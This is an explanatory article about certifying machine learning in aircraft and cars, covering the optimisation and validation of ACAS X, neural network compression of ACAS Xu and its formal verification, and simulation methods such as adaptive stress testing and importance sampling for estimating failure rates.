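# Mykel Kochenderfer on certifying machine learning in aircraft and autonomous vehicles

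## Why learned software is hard to certify, and what ACAS X showed

Mykel Kochenderfer is a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at Stanford University, where he directs the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory (SISL). The lab studies how automated systems should make decisions under uncertainty and how engineers can test them. Kochenderfer trained as a computer scientist and received a doctorate from Edinburgh in 2006. He later worked at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a government-funded research center, on the logic that became ACAS X, a family of systems that keep aircraft from colliding. Much of the case for approving machine learning in aircraft and cars relies on ACAS X as a precedent.

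### The traceability problem

Certification is a regulator's formal finding that a product meets the applicable safety rules. For aircraft software, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its European counterpart accept the standard DO-178C as the usual route. RTCA, a US body that writes aviation standards with industry, published it in 2011.

DO-178C mostly governs how people write the software. The developer turns what the system must do into high-level software requirements, refines those until they are detailed enough to code from, and then writes the code. Every requirement must trace to code and tests, and the developer must remove or justify any code that doesn't trace back to a requirement. For the most critical software, the tests must also show that each condition in the code can by itself change the outcome of the decision it belongs to.

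A neural network fits this scheme badly. Its behavior depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters, that a training procedure adjusts until the network's outputs match a set of examples. The code that runs the network is short and repeatedly multiplies, adds and applies a simple function. An engineer can easily trace that code, and a few test inputs may exercise every line. But the parameters determine almost everything that matters about the network, and nobody can say which requirement any one of them serves. Nor can anyone write low-level requirements for a task like recognizing a runway in a camera image, which is why engineers train a network to do it instead of writing ordinary code.

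The same difficulty arises for any learned component, one whose behavior comes from training data rather than hand-written rules. The developer can satisfy the coverage tests and still know very little about what the component will do with the next input. Nobody wrote the logic of ACAS X by hand either, yet the FAA approved a standard for it.

### How ACAS X picks its advice

Large airliners carry TCAS II, an older system that tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders. When another aircraft might become a threat, TCAS II issues a traffic advisory, which tells the pilots to look for it. If the threat grows, it issues a resolution advisory, which tells them to climb, descend or hold a vertical rate. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes the system's logic as a large collection of rules. TCAS II extends both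 flight paths in straight lines and estimates the time to closest approach and the miss distance. If both are small, it chooses which way to send the aircraft, assuming the pilot responds after five seconds with a standard maneuver. Over the years, engineers added many rules to handle noisy sensors and pilots who respond differently.

Pilots sometimes do not follow TCAS advice. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, one crew received a TCAS instruction to climb but followed an air traffic controller's earlier instruction to descend. The TCAS rules did not reverse the advice to the other aircraft, which was also descending, and the two collided. Engineers later changed the rules to handle that case. Kochenderfer and his co-authors argued that such patches could not make the logic robust in general, because the logic relied on a single prediction of what everyone would do.

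Their alternative was to describe how aircraft and pilots tend to behave and what the system should avoid, then have a computer work out the advice. Such a description is called a Markov decision process. Its states are the relative positions and velocities of the two aircraft, in as many as 10 million combinations, and its actions are the possible advisories, including no advisory. For each state and action, it gives the probabilities of the possible states one step later. To account for pilots who respond late or disobey, the model assigns some probability to a wide range of response delays. It also assigns penalties, with a large one for a near midair collision, a small one for an advisory, and extra ones for reversing an advisory or demanding a steeper climb.

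Dynamic programming then finds the cheapest action in every state by working backwards from the moment of possible collision. At that last moment the costs are known, since the aircraft have either come too close or they have not. One step earlier, the computer can price each action using the costs it already has:

expected cost of action *a* in state *s* = *c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *V*(*s*′)

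Here *c* is the immediate cost of the action, *P* is the probability that state *s* leads to state *s*′, and *V*(*s*′) is the lowest expected cost from *s*′ onwards. The computer keeps the action with the lowest expected cost, records that cost as *V*(*s*), and moves back another step. In the 2012 version, the whole calculation took about ten minutes on one thread of a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes.

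The aircraft carries that table. Once a second, the system takes in new sensor measurements, estimates how likely each possible state is, looks up the matching entries and issues the best advice. It does not learn or change anything in flight.

A single decision with made-up numbers shows how much depends on the costs. Let a collision cost 1. Suppose that in some state the collision risk is 0.020 if the system stays silent and 0.002 if it alerts. With an alert cost of 0.01, alerting has an expected cost of 0.002 + 0.01 = 0.012, which beats 0.020, so the table entry is an alert. Raise the alert cost to 0.02 and alerting comes to 0.022. Now silence is cheaper, and the system accepts ten times the collision risk in that state. The switch happens at an alert cost of 0.018, which is exactly the risk that the alert removes. (In the real calculation staying silent is less stark than this, because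 its price includes the chance to alert a second later.)

### Why anyone would accept that trade

This method can sound callous. Kochenderfer addressed that concern in an interview for a podcast from the chipmaker Intel, saying of safety-critical systems that "the goal is not to drive the probability of failure to zero". He thinks anyone who claims to have done so is either lying or using models that leave out some of what can happen. Sensors sometimes fail, and no one can predict other people perfectly. He gives the example of a two-lane road, where an oncoming car could always swerve at the last moment. A car that had to rule this out could never drive there. Engineers, users and regulators therefore have to agree on which dangers a system is supposed to handle.

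His other reason is that operators will stop paying attention to a warning system that alerts all the time. There is decent evidence that aviation already has this problem. Kochenderfer and his co-authors reported in 2012 that in some situations more than 80% of TCAS alerts came during normal procedures with no collision risk. According to FAA figures cited by The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, only 65% of pilots comply with advisories to climb and 70% with advisories to descend. Nobody has shown definitively why compliance is so low, though studies have found that pilots react more readily when nuisance alerts are rarer.

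If 35% of pilots ignore the alert in the example above, the risk after alerting rises from 0.002 to about 0.008 (0.65 × 0.002 + 0.35 × 0.020). A needless alert therefore makes someone else less safe later, so setting the alert cost at zero is not the safe option.

The costs are also less like moral valuations than they first appear. In the process the 2012 article describes, a panel of experts reviewed the system's behavior and asked for changes such as fewer reversals. The engineers then adjusted the optimization until the behavior was acceptable, without anyone deciding how many false alarms equal a collision.

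### Checking the table

The quality of an optimized table depends on the model used to compute it, so most of the effort went into validation, or checking that a system will behave acceptably in the conditions where it will be used. Real near misses are too rare to supply enough test cases, so Lincoln Laboratory built statistical models of how aircraft meet and used them to simulate encounters. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) report that the laboratory's model was based on 427,367 recorded encounters from 134 radar sites. Earlier models were based on a few thousand at most.

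To check whether such a model was realistic, Kochenderfer told Intel, his team mixed synthetic encounters with real ones and asked human experts to guess which were which. He called it a major milestone when the experts were convinced that the model was "at least in the right ballpark". The team also used numerical measures. These matter because the estimate of collision risk depends on the model producing dangerous encounters at the right rate, and experts' failure to spot fakes shows only that individual encounters look plausible.

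In addition to using the encounter model, the team replayed more than 100,000 radar recordings of real encounters that had set off TCAS. It also simulated specific procedures, such as approaches to parallel runways, including pilot and controller errors, and ran the stress tests from the development of TCAS. After each round, the experts reviewed the statistics and picked out odd individual cases, the engineers revised the logic, and the team ran everything again. The 2012 article reports six such rounds.

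By then ACAS X cut collision risk by 47% compared with TCAS. The risk ratio, which is the probability of a near midair collision with the system divided by the probability without it, fell from about 0.09 to 0.048. ACAS X also issued 56% fewer alerts when aircraft were deliberately passing 500 feet apart vertically, and 78% fewer at 1,000 feet. These are the developers' own simulation results for an early version. For the later airplane version, The Air Current reports a 20% reduction in midair collision risk and 65% fewer nuisance alerts. The two sets of figures may well not be comparable, but the difference is a reason not to treat 47% as a settled figure for ACAS X.

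ACAS X did worse than TCAS on parallel runway approaches. It issued 2,783 more advisories, an increase of more than a third, because the model used for the optimization did not include that kind of approach. This may be the article's most useful result for the question of learned software, because the optimization worked well on the model it was given, and separate test data exposed the omission. The ACAS X family now includes a variant, ACAS Xo, for operations like these.

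### Sixteen years of paperwork

The FAA was involved from the start. In January 2010, Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues set out the approach in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, a Lincoln Laboratory report prepared for the agency. By October 2012, an FAA program office owned the project and had issued the *Concept of Operations for the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X*. The developers had by then briefed RTCA and European officials, and the FAA was planning a flight test for 2013. The new logic would be installed in an existing TCAS unit so that any difference in performance would come from the logic alone.

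RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published a joint standard (DO-385/ED-256) in 2018. It covers ACAS Xo and ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft that is meant to replace TCAS II. In 2020 the FAA issued a technical standard order for both, which sets the minimum performance equipment must meet to be approved. The Air Current reports that the FAA stopped accepting applications for new TCAS designs in 2022, and that on March 2, 2026 it released the orders for ACAS Xu, the version for large uncrewed aircraft. The standard for the helicopter version, ACAS Xr, was still unfinished then.

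The ACAS X standard has been approved, but early in 2026 the FAA had yet to certify any commercial ACAS X product for airplanes. AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance*, from June 2026, reports that Europe has approved ACAS Xa for operation but nobody has deployed it. The FAA requires it only on entirely new aircraft designs, and a product manager at ACSS, which makes TCAS equipment, told AIN that this delays its arrival until between 2035 and 2040.

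### What the Potomac collision added

On January 29, 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided over the Potomac River near Washington, killing 67 people. The jet carried TCAS II. A year later the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, presented its findings, including simulations of what newer equipment would have done.

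Wagner (2026), in the NTSB presentation *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, reported that TCAS II worked as designed. It gave the jet's crew a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision, but no resolution advisory, because TCAS II suppresses those below 900 feet when an aircraft is descending. ACAS Xa would have given the traffic advisory eight seconds earlier. This gain is limited because pilots are instructed not to maneuver on a traffic advisory alone, and ACAS Xa has the same altitude cutoffs as TCAS II. Lowering the cutoff to 300 feet in simulation cut the risk of a near midair collision by more than 90%. Fitting the helicopter with a development version of ACAS Xr cut the risk by more than 50%, with no change to the jet.

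The biggest improvement came from changing a hand-set threshold that the optimized logic had inherited. The designers kept the old cutoffs in ACAS Xa to match what crews had learned on TCAS. Those cutoffs reflect the same alert trade-off. They were set decades ago, for the technology of the time, as a compromise to limit nuisance alerts near airports. Lowering them might still be a mistake, because an aircraft close to the ground may be unable to climb fast enough to follow the advice. A percentage from the study of one accident also does not give the effect across all traffic.

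In a February 17, 2026 letter, the NTSB (2026) recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on newly built aircraft that must carry TCAS, and require that existing ones be retrofitted. It also asked the FAA to study lower cutoffs, to require them if they prove safe, and to require ACAS Xr on all helicopters in the airspace around the busiest airports once the standard exists. The FAA answered in May. According to The Air Current, it agreed to update the standards, possibly including the cutoffs, but did not commit to requiring ACAS X before that work is done. It promised its next update by May 31, 2027. In September the NTSB classed 11 of the FAA's 33 replies as unacceptable, according to Airways' *NTSB Rejects FAA Responses to 11 of 33 DCA Crash Safety Recommendations*. It publicly singled out the reply about ADS-B In, the equipment that receives other aircraft's position broadcasts.

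On December 7, 2026, House and Senate leaders announced a compromise bill. Walsh (2026), in *Congress Reaches Deal on ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*, reports that it would require ADS-B In by the end of 2031 on aircraft that already have to broadcast their position. For ACAS X, the bill only directs the FAA to develop a plan. The ADS-B In mandate would still help ACAS X indirectly, because an aircraft needs ADS-B In before it can have ACAS X. The bill had not yet passed, but ABC News, in *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026), expected a vote within days.

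### How far the precedent reaches

ACAS X's developers used data to model how aircraft and pilots behave, then computed the system's advice by finding the action with the lowest penalty for every state in the model. Training a neural network gives no comparable assurance, because it yields parameters that did well on the examples, and the developer has to find out what they do elsewhere. This difference matters a lot for certification. People often describe ACAS X as machine learning, including The Air Current and MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a project page from a Massachusetts computing center. That label is defensible if it means that a computer produced the logic with the help of data, but it blurs the difference between the two methods.

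Engineers can also inspect the table. It has 10 million entries, too many to read one by one, but they can plot slices of it and look for the cause of anything strange. Kochenderfer and his co-authors give an example from a simplified version. When the two aircraft were at nearly the same altitude, the table delayed the alert, which surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. The reason was that waiting a moment shows which aircraft will end up higher, so the system avoids giving advice it would have to reverse. The same plots showed no alerts in the last five seconds before a collision, because of an assumption that pilots need exactly five seconds to respond. When the engineers changed that assumption, the behavior changed too.

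The table also eased the traceability problem. The 2012 article proposed that authorities standardize and certify the table, then give it to manufacturers. A manufacturer's software then only has to look up the right entry and act on it, which ordinary tests can check. The harder question of whether the entries are any good is settled in the standard rather than the code, and the FAA and the standards bodies judged it on simulation results and expert review.

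That second judgment is the part of the precedent that carries over. Regulators relied on statistical evidence to accept logic that no human wrote, with an agreed level of remaining risk. The method used to develop ACAS X would suit a neural network just as well. Developers would test the network on data that the optimizer never used, compare it with the system already in service, and revise the design when experts send it back. The parallel runway result suggests that a learned component would need these checks at least as much as ACAS X did.

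Much of the rest does not carry over. ACAS X works from a few tracked quantities, such as relative altitude and vertical speed, while a network that processes camera images has too many possible inputs to list in a table. ACAS Xa advises a human pilot, and only after other layers of protection have failed. It also had a certified predecessor to improve on, TCAS II, whereas a self-driving car has none. ACAS Xa is not in airline service, so the precedent so far covers only the approval of a design, and it is not yet known how well the approval process predicted real performance.

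Kochenderfer is cautious about moving from tables to neural networks. He told Intel that image and speech processing have to use neural networks because nothing else works as well, but that for the decisions that follow, "maybe more interpretable methods would be better". Researchers in his field did use neural networks for decisions when they compressed the large ACAS Xu tables to save memory. They could no longer look up an entry to see what the system would do, so they needed mathematical proof instead.

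## What can be proved about a neural network

Kochenderfer tentatively expressed doubts about using neural networks for decisions in the Intel interview, a podcast episode dated August 15, 2022 (Cyber Security Inside, 2022). He said that engineers disagree about how large a role networks should play in safety-critical systems, and that people already trust their own biological neural networks to fly and drive, at least to some extent.

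Kochenderfer also described a partial remedy, in which engineers study a surrogate model, a simpler model such as a decision tree that imitates the network's choices. He said the copy is imperfect but may give engineers "a warm feeling in our hearts" about deploying the system. He was right to keep the claim modest, because the network could do something terrible on the inputs where the two models disagree.

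### Why ACAS Xu got a network

SISL's best-known network makes decisions, which is the use Kochenderfer had doubts about. Its purpose was to save memory in ACAS Xu, a system that can tell an uncrewed aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly. ACAS Xu's table scores each option for every combination of seven quantities, such as the distance to the other aircraft and both speeds. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) explain in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the full table took up hundreds of gigabytes, and that dropping states where the scores barely change still left more than 2 GB. They wanted something under about 120 MB that would run on older avionics, because certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive.

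The researchers trained a network to reproduce the table's scores, and it needed only 2.4 MB. Its advisory differed from the table's in about 2% of states. Decision trees of up to 100 MB differed in more than 6%, which gives some idea of how rough a readable surrogate might be. But the network took 50 times as long to run as the table lookup, so the researchers replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

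In simulation, the first set of 45 networks led to 25% more near midair collisions than the table did. One problem was a penalty that made the scores jump, because small networks copy jumps badly. The researchers took the penalty out of the training data, added it back to the networks' output, and adjusted the training again. The networks then had 1.451 near midair collisions per 10,000 encounters, against 1.472 for the table. That is a difference of about 20 in the 10 million simulated encounters, so the networks probably matched the table rather than beat it. The networks also reversed their advice slightly more often than the table did.

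These networks were prototypes. In 2018 Julian and colleagues called neural networks in safety-critical certified avionics "unprecedented". It is unclear whether any published ACAS X standard would let a manufacturer install a neural network in place of the table.

### Proving something about every input

Even 10 million simulated encounters leave some inputs untested. Formal verification proves mathematically that a model of a system satisfies a stated property for every input in a given range.

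The ACAS Xu networks use a simple function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Take a tiny network with one input:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x between 0 and 2

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that f never exceeds 1. The quickest method tracks the range of possible values through the network one step at a time. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1, so f lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. The upper bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because f could reach 2 only if x were 2 in the first term and at most 1 in the second.

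Splitting the range at x = 1 solves the problem. Below 1, the second ReLU is zero, so f(x) = x, which is at most 1. Above 1, both ReLUs pass their inputs through, so f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1. The property holds on both halves and therefore everywhere. The split works because it leaves a linear formula on each half, where the two x's can cancel. (Interval bounds alone would still allow a value of 2 on the upper half.)

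A network with 300 ReLUs could require up to 2³⁰⁰ such cases, or about 10⁹⁰. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett, Kochenderfer and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every network. Their algorithm searches for a counterexample, an allowed input whose output breaks the property. It first treats the network as a set of linear equations and ignores the ReLU conditions. Then it adjusts values to repair the broken ReLUs, and splits one into its two cases only after repairing it five times. It also narrows the range of each value, which often rules out one case without a split. The researchers often needed to split only about 10% of the ReLUs before the rest were settled. If the search exhausts every case without finding a counterexample, the property is proved.

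They tried ten properties on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, each with 300 ReLUs. The table lists seven of the properties and the total computing time for the queries that finished.

| Situation and required behavior | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores better than a fixed threshold | Proved on 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Proved on 1, violated on 35 | 23 hours |
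| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Both proved on 42 | 11 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | Proved on 1 | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | Timed out on 1 | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | Violated on 1 | 11 hours |

Reluplex proved the other three properties, on one network each, in between 5.5 and 50 hours.

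The team decided that the 35 violations were acceptable and the property itself was wrong, because the networks strongly favor repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. The violation after "weak left" was a real error, in which the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network.

Those run times are out of date, and speed is no longer the obstacle to verifying networks this small. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47. The tools ran on machines with graphics processors, so hardware explains part of the gain in speed. Researchers at Stony Brook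 University built one of the three, Vibecheck, in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code.

### From one answer to a whole flight

Each of the ten properties concerns a single output of a network. But ACAS Xu produces a new output every second, so a network could satisfy all ten and still steer an aircraft into a collision, for instance by alternating between left and right.

Reachability analysis covers the whole encounter. The engineer divides the possible situations into small cells and uses a verifier to find every advisory the network might give anywhere in each cell. The engineer then marks every cell the aircraft could reach a second later by following those advisories, and repeats the process. If no reachable cell contains a collision, the system is safe under the assumed aircraft motion. Julian and Kochenderfer did this for simplified networks inspired by ACAS X and proved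 some of them safe. When they loosened their assumptions about aircraft motion, unsafe encounters could appear.

This method assumes the worst in every cell, so with realistic pilots it may conclude that a collision is always possible. In 2021 Sydney Katz and co-authors at SISL, including Kochenderfer, used probabilities instead. (The first author of the Reluplex paper is a different Katz, Guy.) Their approach puts an upper bound *p* on the probability that an encounter ends in a collision:

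*p*(*s*) = max over *a* in *A*(*s*) of Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *p*(*s*′)

Here *A*(*s*) is the set of advisories the network might give somewhere in cell *s*. The calculation resembles the one behind the ACAS X tables, but it uses collision probability instead of cost and the worst possible advisory instead of the best. The result is a probability that a regulator could compare with a target, and it fits Kochenderfer's view that nobody can reduce the probability of failure to zero. Its accuracy depends on the transition probabilities *P*, which come from a model of how aircraft move.

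The ACAS Xu prototype itself did worse. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, found that it allows collisions even under favorable assumptions: perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They started from near collisions, with the aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and no vertical separation, and worked backwards one second at a time. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid so that they only had to run the networks at a finite number of points. Some paths led back to aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active. They then refined the grid until they found collisions that the original networks, without rounding, also allow.

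The networks had already failed sometimes in simulation, but those simulations included sensor noise. In Bak and Tran's encounters, only the advice was wrong. This seems to me the most serious result against the prototype.

 

However, a counterexample doesn't show how often such an encounter would occur, or whether the fault came from the compression or was already in the table. Bak and Tran also showed that the rounded system is safe if the aircraft's own speed stays within tighter limits. This suggests that a practical response is to narrow the permitted conditions of use until the system can be proved safe within them.

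Verification has also exposed a flaw in a Boeing collision avoidance network. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a presentation from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, describes a check of the network with Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. The network always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction, as it should. But the check showed that it failed to turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. Finding a counterexample doesn't repair a network, and engineers who retrain one have to check every property again.

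### Rounding errors and wrong answers

Proofs about networks usually treat numbers as exact, but computers round them, and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A property that holds with exact arithmetic may therefore narrowly fail for the network on the aircraft. The verifier also rounds numbers, so Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error in Reluplex and reset part of the calculation when it grew too large. They acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct result.

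The standard in aviation is higher than that. In *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, Urban and Miné (2021) conclude from existing practice that formal methods for safety-critical software should be sound, meaning that they prove only things that are true of the real program. They say soundness should extend to floating-point arithmetic, in which computers round their results.

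The competition has had trouble with this as well. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that narrowly missed a property's limits, so in principle one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules for 2026 but concede that borderline cases still depend on the software that runs the network. Some tools also have ordinary bugs. In the main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The overall winner did so once and the worst tool 955 times, which its developer partly blames on a last-minute bug.

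These problems have decent answers. PyRAT, another of the tools that settled every ACAS Xu query, accounts for floating-point error when it runs on an ordinary processor, according to its developers. The organizers eventually want every tool to produce a proof that others can check. For a small network, engineers can also round the inputs to a fixed grid and run the real software at every grid point. This removes the approximation, but the network then works much like the table it replaced.

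### The trouble with cameras

ACAS Xu is easier to verify than an image classifier because each input has a meaning. An engineer can express "the intruder is directly ahead and approaching" as limits on a few numbers. Single pixels have no such meaning, so researchers often prove local robustness instead. They take a picture that the network classifies correctly and prove that no small change to the pixels would alter the answer. The proof applies only to small changes to that one picture, so it doesn't cover fog or dusk, which change thousands of pixels by a lot.

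Larger networks are harder to verify. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and about 13,000 parameters each, while the largest image network in the 2026 competition has about 150,000 inputs and 138 million parameters. The best tool settled 80% of queries on one set of mid-sized image networks, and 63% on a set that included deliberately difficult queries.

One way around the problem is to attach a second network that generates the pictures. Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark of this kind, for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. The generator draws each view from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that vary the surroundings, so the verifier has four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. Nine tools settled all 60 queries. But the proof covers only pictures that the generator can draw.

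Even when the inputs are simple, somebody has to show that the chosen range matches real use. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) work with simplified versions of ACAS X at the German Aerospace Center. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, they write that demonstrating sufficient coverage of the operating conditions "remains largely unresolved", although Europe's aviation regulator asks for it.

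Proof works best for the tasks that least need a neural network. Cofer notes that collision avoidance can be done without a network, that using one mainly saves memory or computing time, and that engineers may be able to show that such a network has no unintended behavior. Networks are good at perception, but it is the hardest task to verify. This makes Kochenderfer's division of labor awkward, because if designers kept networks out of decisions, the networks left on board would mostly be the ones that current tools handle worst.

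### A backup on board

The usual reply is that a network doesn't have to be proved safe if a simpler system can take over when it fails. Cofer describes a demonstration in which a neural network and a conventional backup planner each generated a plan to avoid another aircraft. A run-time monitor, which checks a system while it operates, predicted the other aircraft's path and the result of each plan, then selected one of the plans. The scenarios included a moving storm cell and a deliberately defective network.

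This design moves much of the certification burden to the monitor and the backup, which engineers can write as ordinary software and trace to requirements. The alert trade-off applies here too, because a monitor that intervenes too readily loses the benefit of the network, and one that waits too long may leave the backup no room to maneuver. The monitor also needs reliable information. In the demonstration, it received the intruder's position from ADS-B broadcasts, so it did not depend on a camera network to detect the other aircraft. Pedestrians do not broadcast their positions, so a car's monitor needs a second sensor, and the developer has to estimate how often both sensors would miss the same person.

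## Finding rare failures in simulation, and combining simulation with proof

Engineers have to rely largely on simulation to estimate how often two sensors miss the same pedestrian, because real cases are too rare and too dangerous to collect. Simulation-based validation runs a system in a modeled world to find failures and estimate how often they would occur. It works on networks far too large for a verifier, since engineers only have to run the system and observe the results. But it doesn't provide the guarantee that a proof does, and naive simulation takes an enormous amount of computing.

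### The cost of waiting for a failure

The simplest method draws conditions at random from a model of how people will use the system, runs the system in each, and counts the failures. If the failure probability is *p*, the fraction of failures in *n* runs has a standard deviation of about √(*p*/*n*). Dividing by *p* gives the relative error *e* = 1/√(*pn*), so the number of runs needed is

*n* ≈ 1 / (*p* · *e*²)

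For a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ and an error of 10%, that comes to a billion runs.

An engineer who sees no failures in *n* runs can still put an upper bound on the failure probability *p*. The chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so 3/*n* is a 95% upper bound on *p*. Thirty million clean runs would support a claim of 10⁻⁷, but only for the version tested. A retrained network would need a new set of runs.

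In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) collected 1,000 failures of a simulated lunar lander to check a faster method. The lander is a standard toy problem in which the craft fails if it misses its landing pad. It failed only about once in 1.8 million attempts, so collecting the failures took two billion runs, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core. The same number of runs would take far longer in a realistic driving simulator.

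Kochenderfer, a co-author of that paper, described the same problem in *The Evolution of Safety* (2025), an interview with Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). He said engineers need a sizable collection of failures to work out what kinds there are and how likely they are, but brute-force simulation may run for a very long time before it finds one. His lab therefore uses AI to guide the search.

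### Three tasks

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, which Kochenderfer co-authored, describe a common setup for such searches. A system operates in a simulated environment and has to maintain some safety property. An adversary, which is just another algorithm, feeds in disturbances such as sensor noise or the movements of other people, and a probability model gives the likelihood of each sequence of disturbances. The adversary can then have one of three tasks:

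- find any sequence that causes a failure, which the survey calls falsification;
- find the most likely sequence that causes a failure;
- estimate the probability of failure.

Falsification alone is not much use for a car in a city. Anthony Corso, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, pointed out in Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (2022) that some pathological situation will always cause a crash. Kochenderfer's two-lane road is an example. A regulator mostly needs the probability of failure, but Corso said that only one of the nine available tools in the survey estimated it.

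Kochenderfer's textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, released as a preprint in 2025, puts these tasks and formal verification into one framework. The engineer writes a model of the system and a specification of acceptable behavior, then chooses an algorithm to check the model against the specification. He told Stanford HAI that the book came from a worry that people would depend on AI systems before anyone properly understood them. He wanted engineers to have tools for making systems safe as well as for getting them certified.

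### Stress testing a car at a crosswalk

Adaptive stress testing addresses the second task by having a learning algorithm control the disturbances and giving it a better score for causing a failure through more likely disturbances. Researchers first used it on an aircraft collision avoidance system. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) applied it to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour.

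At each step, the algorithm chose how the pedestrians accelerated and how much noise affected the car's sensors. The more unusual those choices were, the larger its penalty. If the run ended without a collision, the penalty grew by 10,000, plus 1,000 for each unit of distance between the car and the nearest pedestrian. This scoring favors finding a collision first and then making it as ordinary as possible.

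As a deliberate weakness, the car's driving rules ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road. In one of three scenarios, the pedestrian started four meters from the middle of the car's lane, and the algorithm found a collision with a score of −1.7, where zero is the best possible. This meant the pedestrian hardly had to do anything except keep walking. The researchers could conclude that the car needed to look beyond the curb.

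The researchers learned less from the other two scenarios. The best scores were −62 and −52, and the car hit the pedestrians because they turned toward it. The algorithm had worked as designed, since the researchers had counted every collision as a failure, no matter who was to blame.

Koren and colleagues reported that a neural network needed less than 1% of the simulator steps that an older method, tree search, needed to find collisions. Their results support this in two scenarios. In the scenario with the useful failure, the network needed 43% as many steps, and the totals for tree search had been multiplied by 100 to allow for repeated runs.

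A related weakness is that the search keeps finding the same failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019), which Kochenderfer also co-authored, describes a test with two cars and two pedestrians. The search found 25 failures, and in all of them a pedestrian moved too close to a car that had already stopped. When the researchers rewarded the search for finding failures that differed from earlier ones, it found 15 of that kind and ten that an engineer could fix. In four of those ten, the car braked too little for a pedestrian, and in the other six, the second car followed the first too closely.

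In all these tests the car followed hand-written rules. The method should apply equally to a learned driver, because it doesn't need access to the system's internals, but the crosswalk results are not evidence about learned drivers.

### From failures to a probability

A search that hunts for failures finds far more of them than would occur in normal use, so the raw count says nothing about risk. Importance sampling corrects for this. The engineer draws conditions *x* from a distribution *q* that favors failures, then weights each result by how much likelier those conditions are in real use:

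*P*(failure) ≈ (1/*n*) Σ [*p*(*xᵢ*) / *q*(*xᵢ*)] · *f*(*xᵢ*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability of the conditions in real use, and *f*(*x*) is 1 if the system fails and 0 if it does not.

Suppose a landing system fails only in dense fog, which occurs on one approach in 10,000, and that it fails on half of those foggy approaches. Plain simulation would include about one foggy approach in every 10,000 runs. If the engineer makes half the runs foggy, each foggy run has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. A thousand runs then give about 250 failures, and the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00005, which is the true failure rate. The estimate would still leave out failures in conditions that *q* never samples, for example if low sun also blinded the camera but no run included it.

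*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to a neural network that finds runways in camera images. Xwing, a company developing an autonomous cargo aircraft, funded the work and supplied two of the authors. The researchers generated images in the flight simulator X-Plane, varying the angle of the approach and the distance to the runway. Their model of normal use put most approaches near three degrees and gave more weight to short distances. They counted it as a failure when the network did not detect the runway.

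Their method builds a statistical model of the detector that takes little compute to run. The model predicts whether the detector will fail at each angle and distance, and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. In every round the algorithm tests three new images: one where the model is most uncertain, one on the predicted border between success and failure, and one from the region where the model predicts that failures are likely. It then updates the model with the results. After 333 rounds the detector had processed 999 images and failed on 571 of them, whereas plain simulation would have found about six failures.

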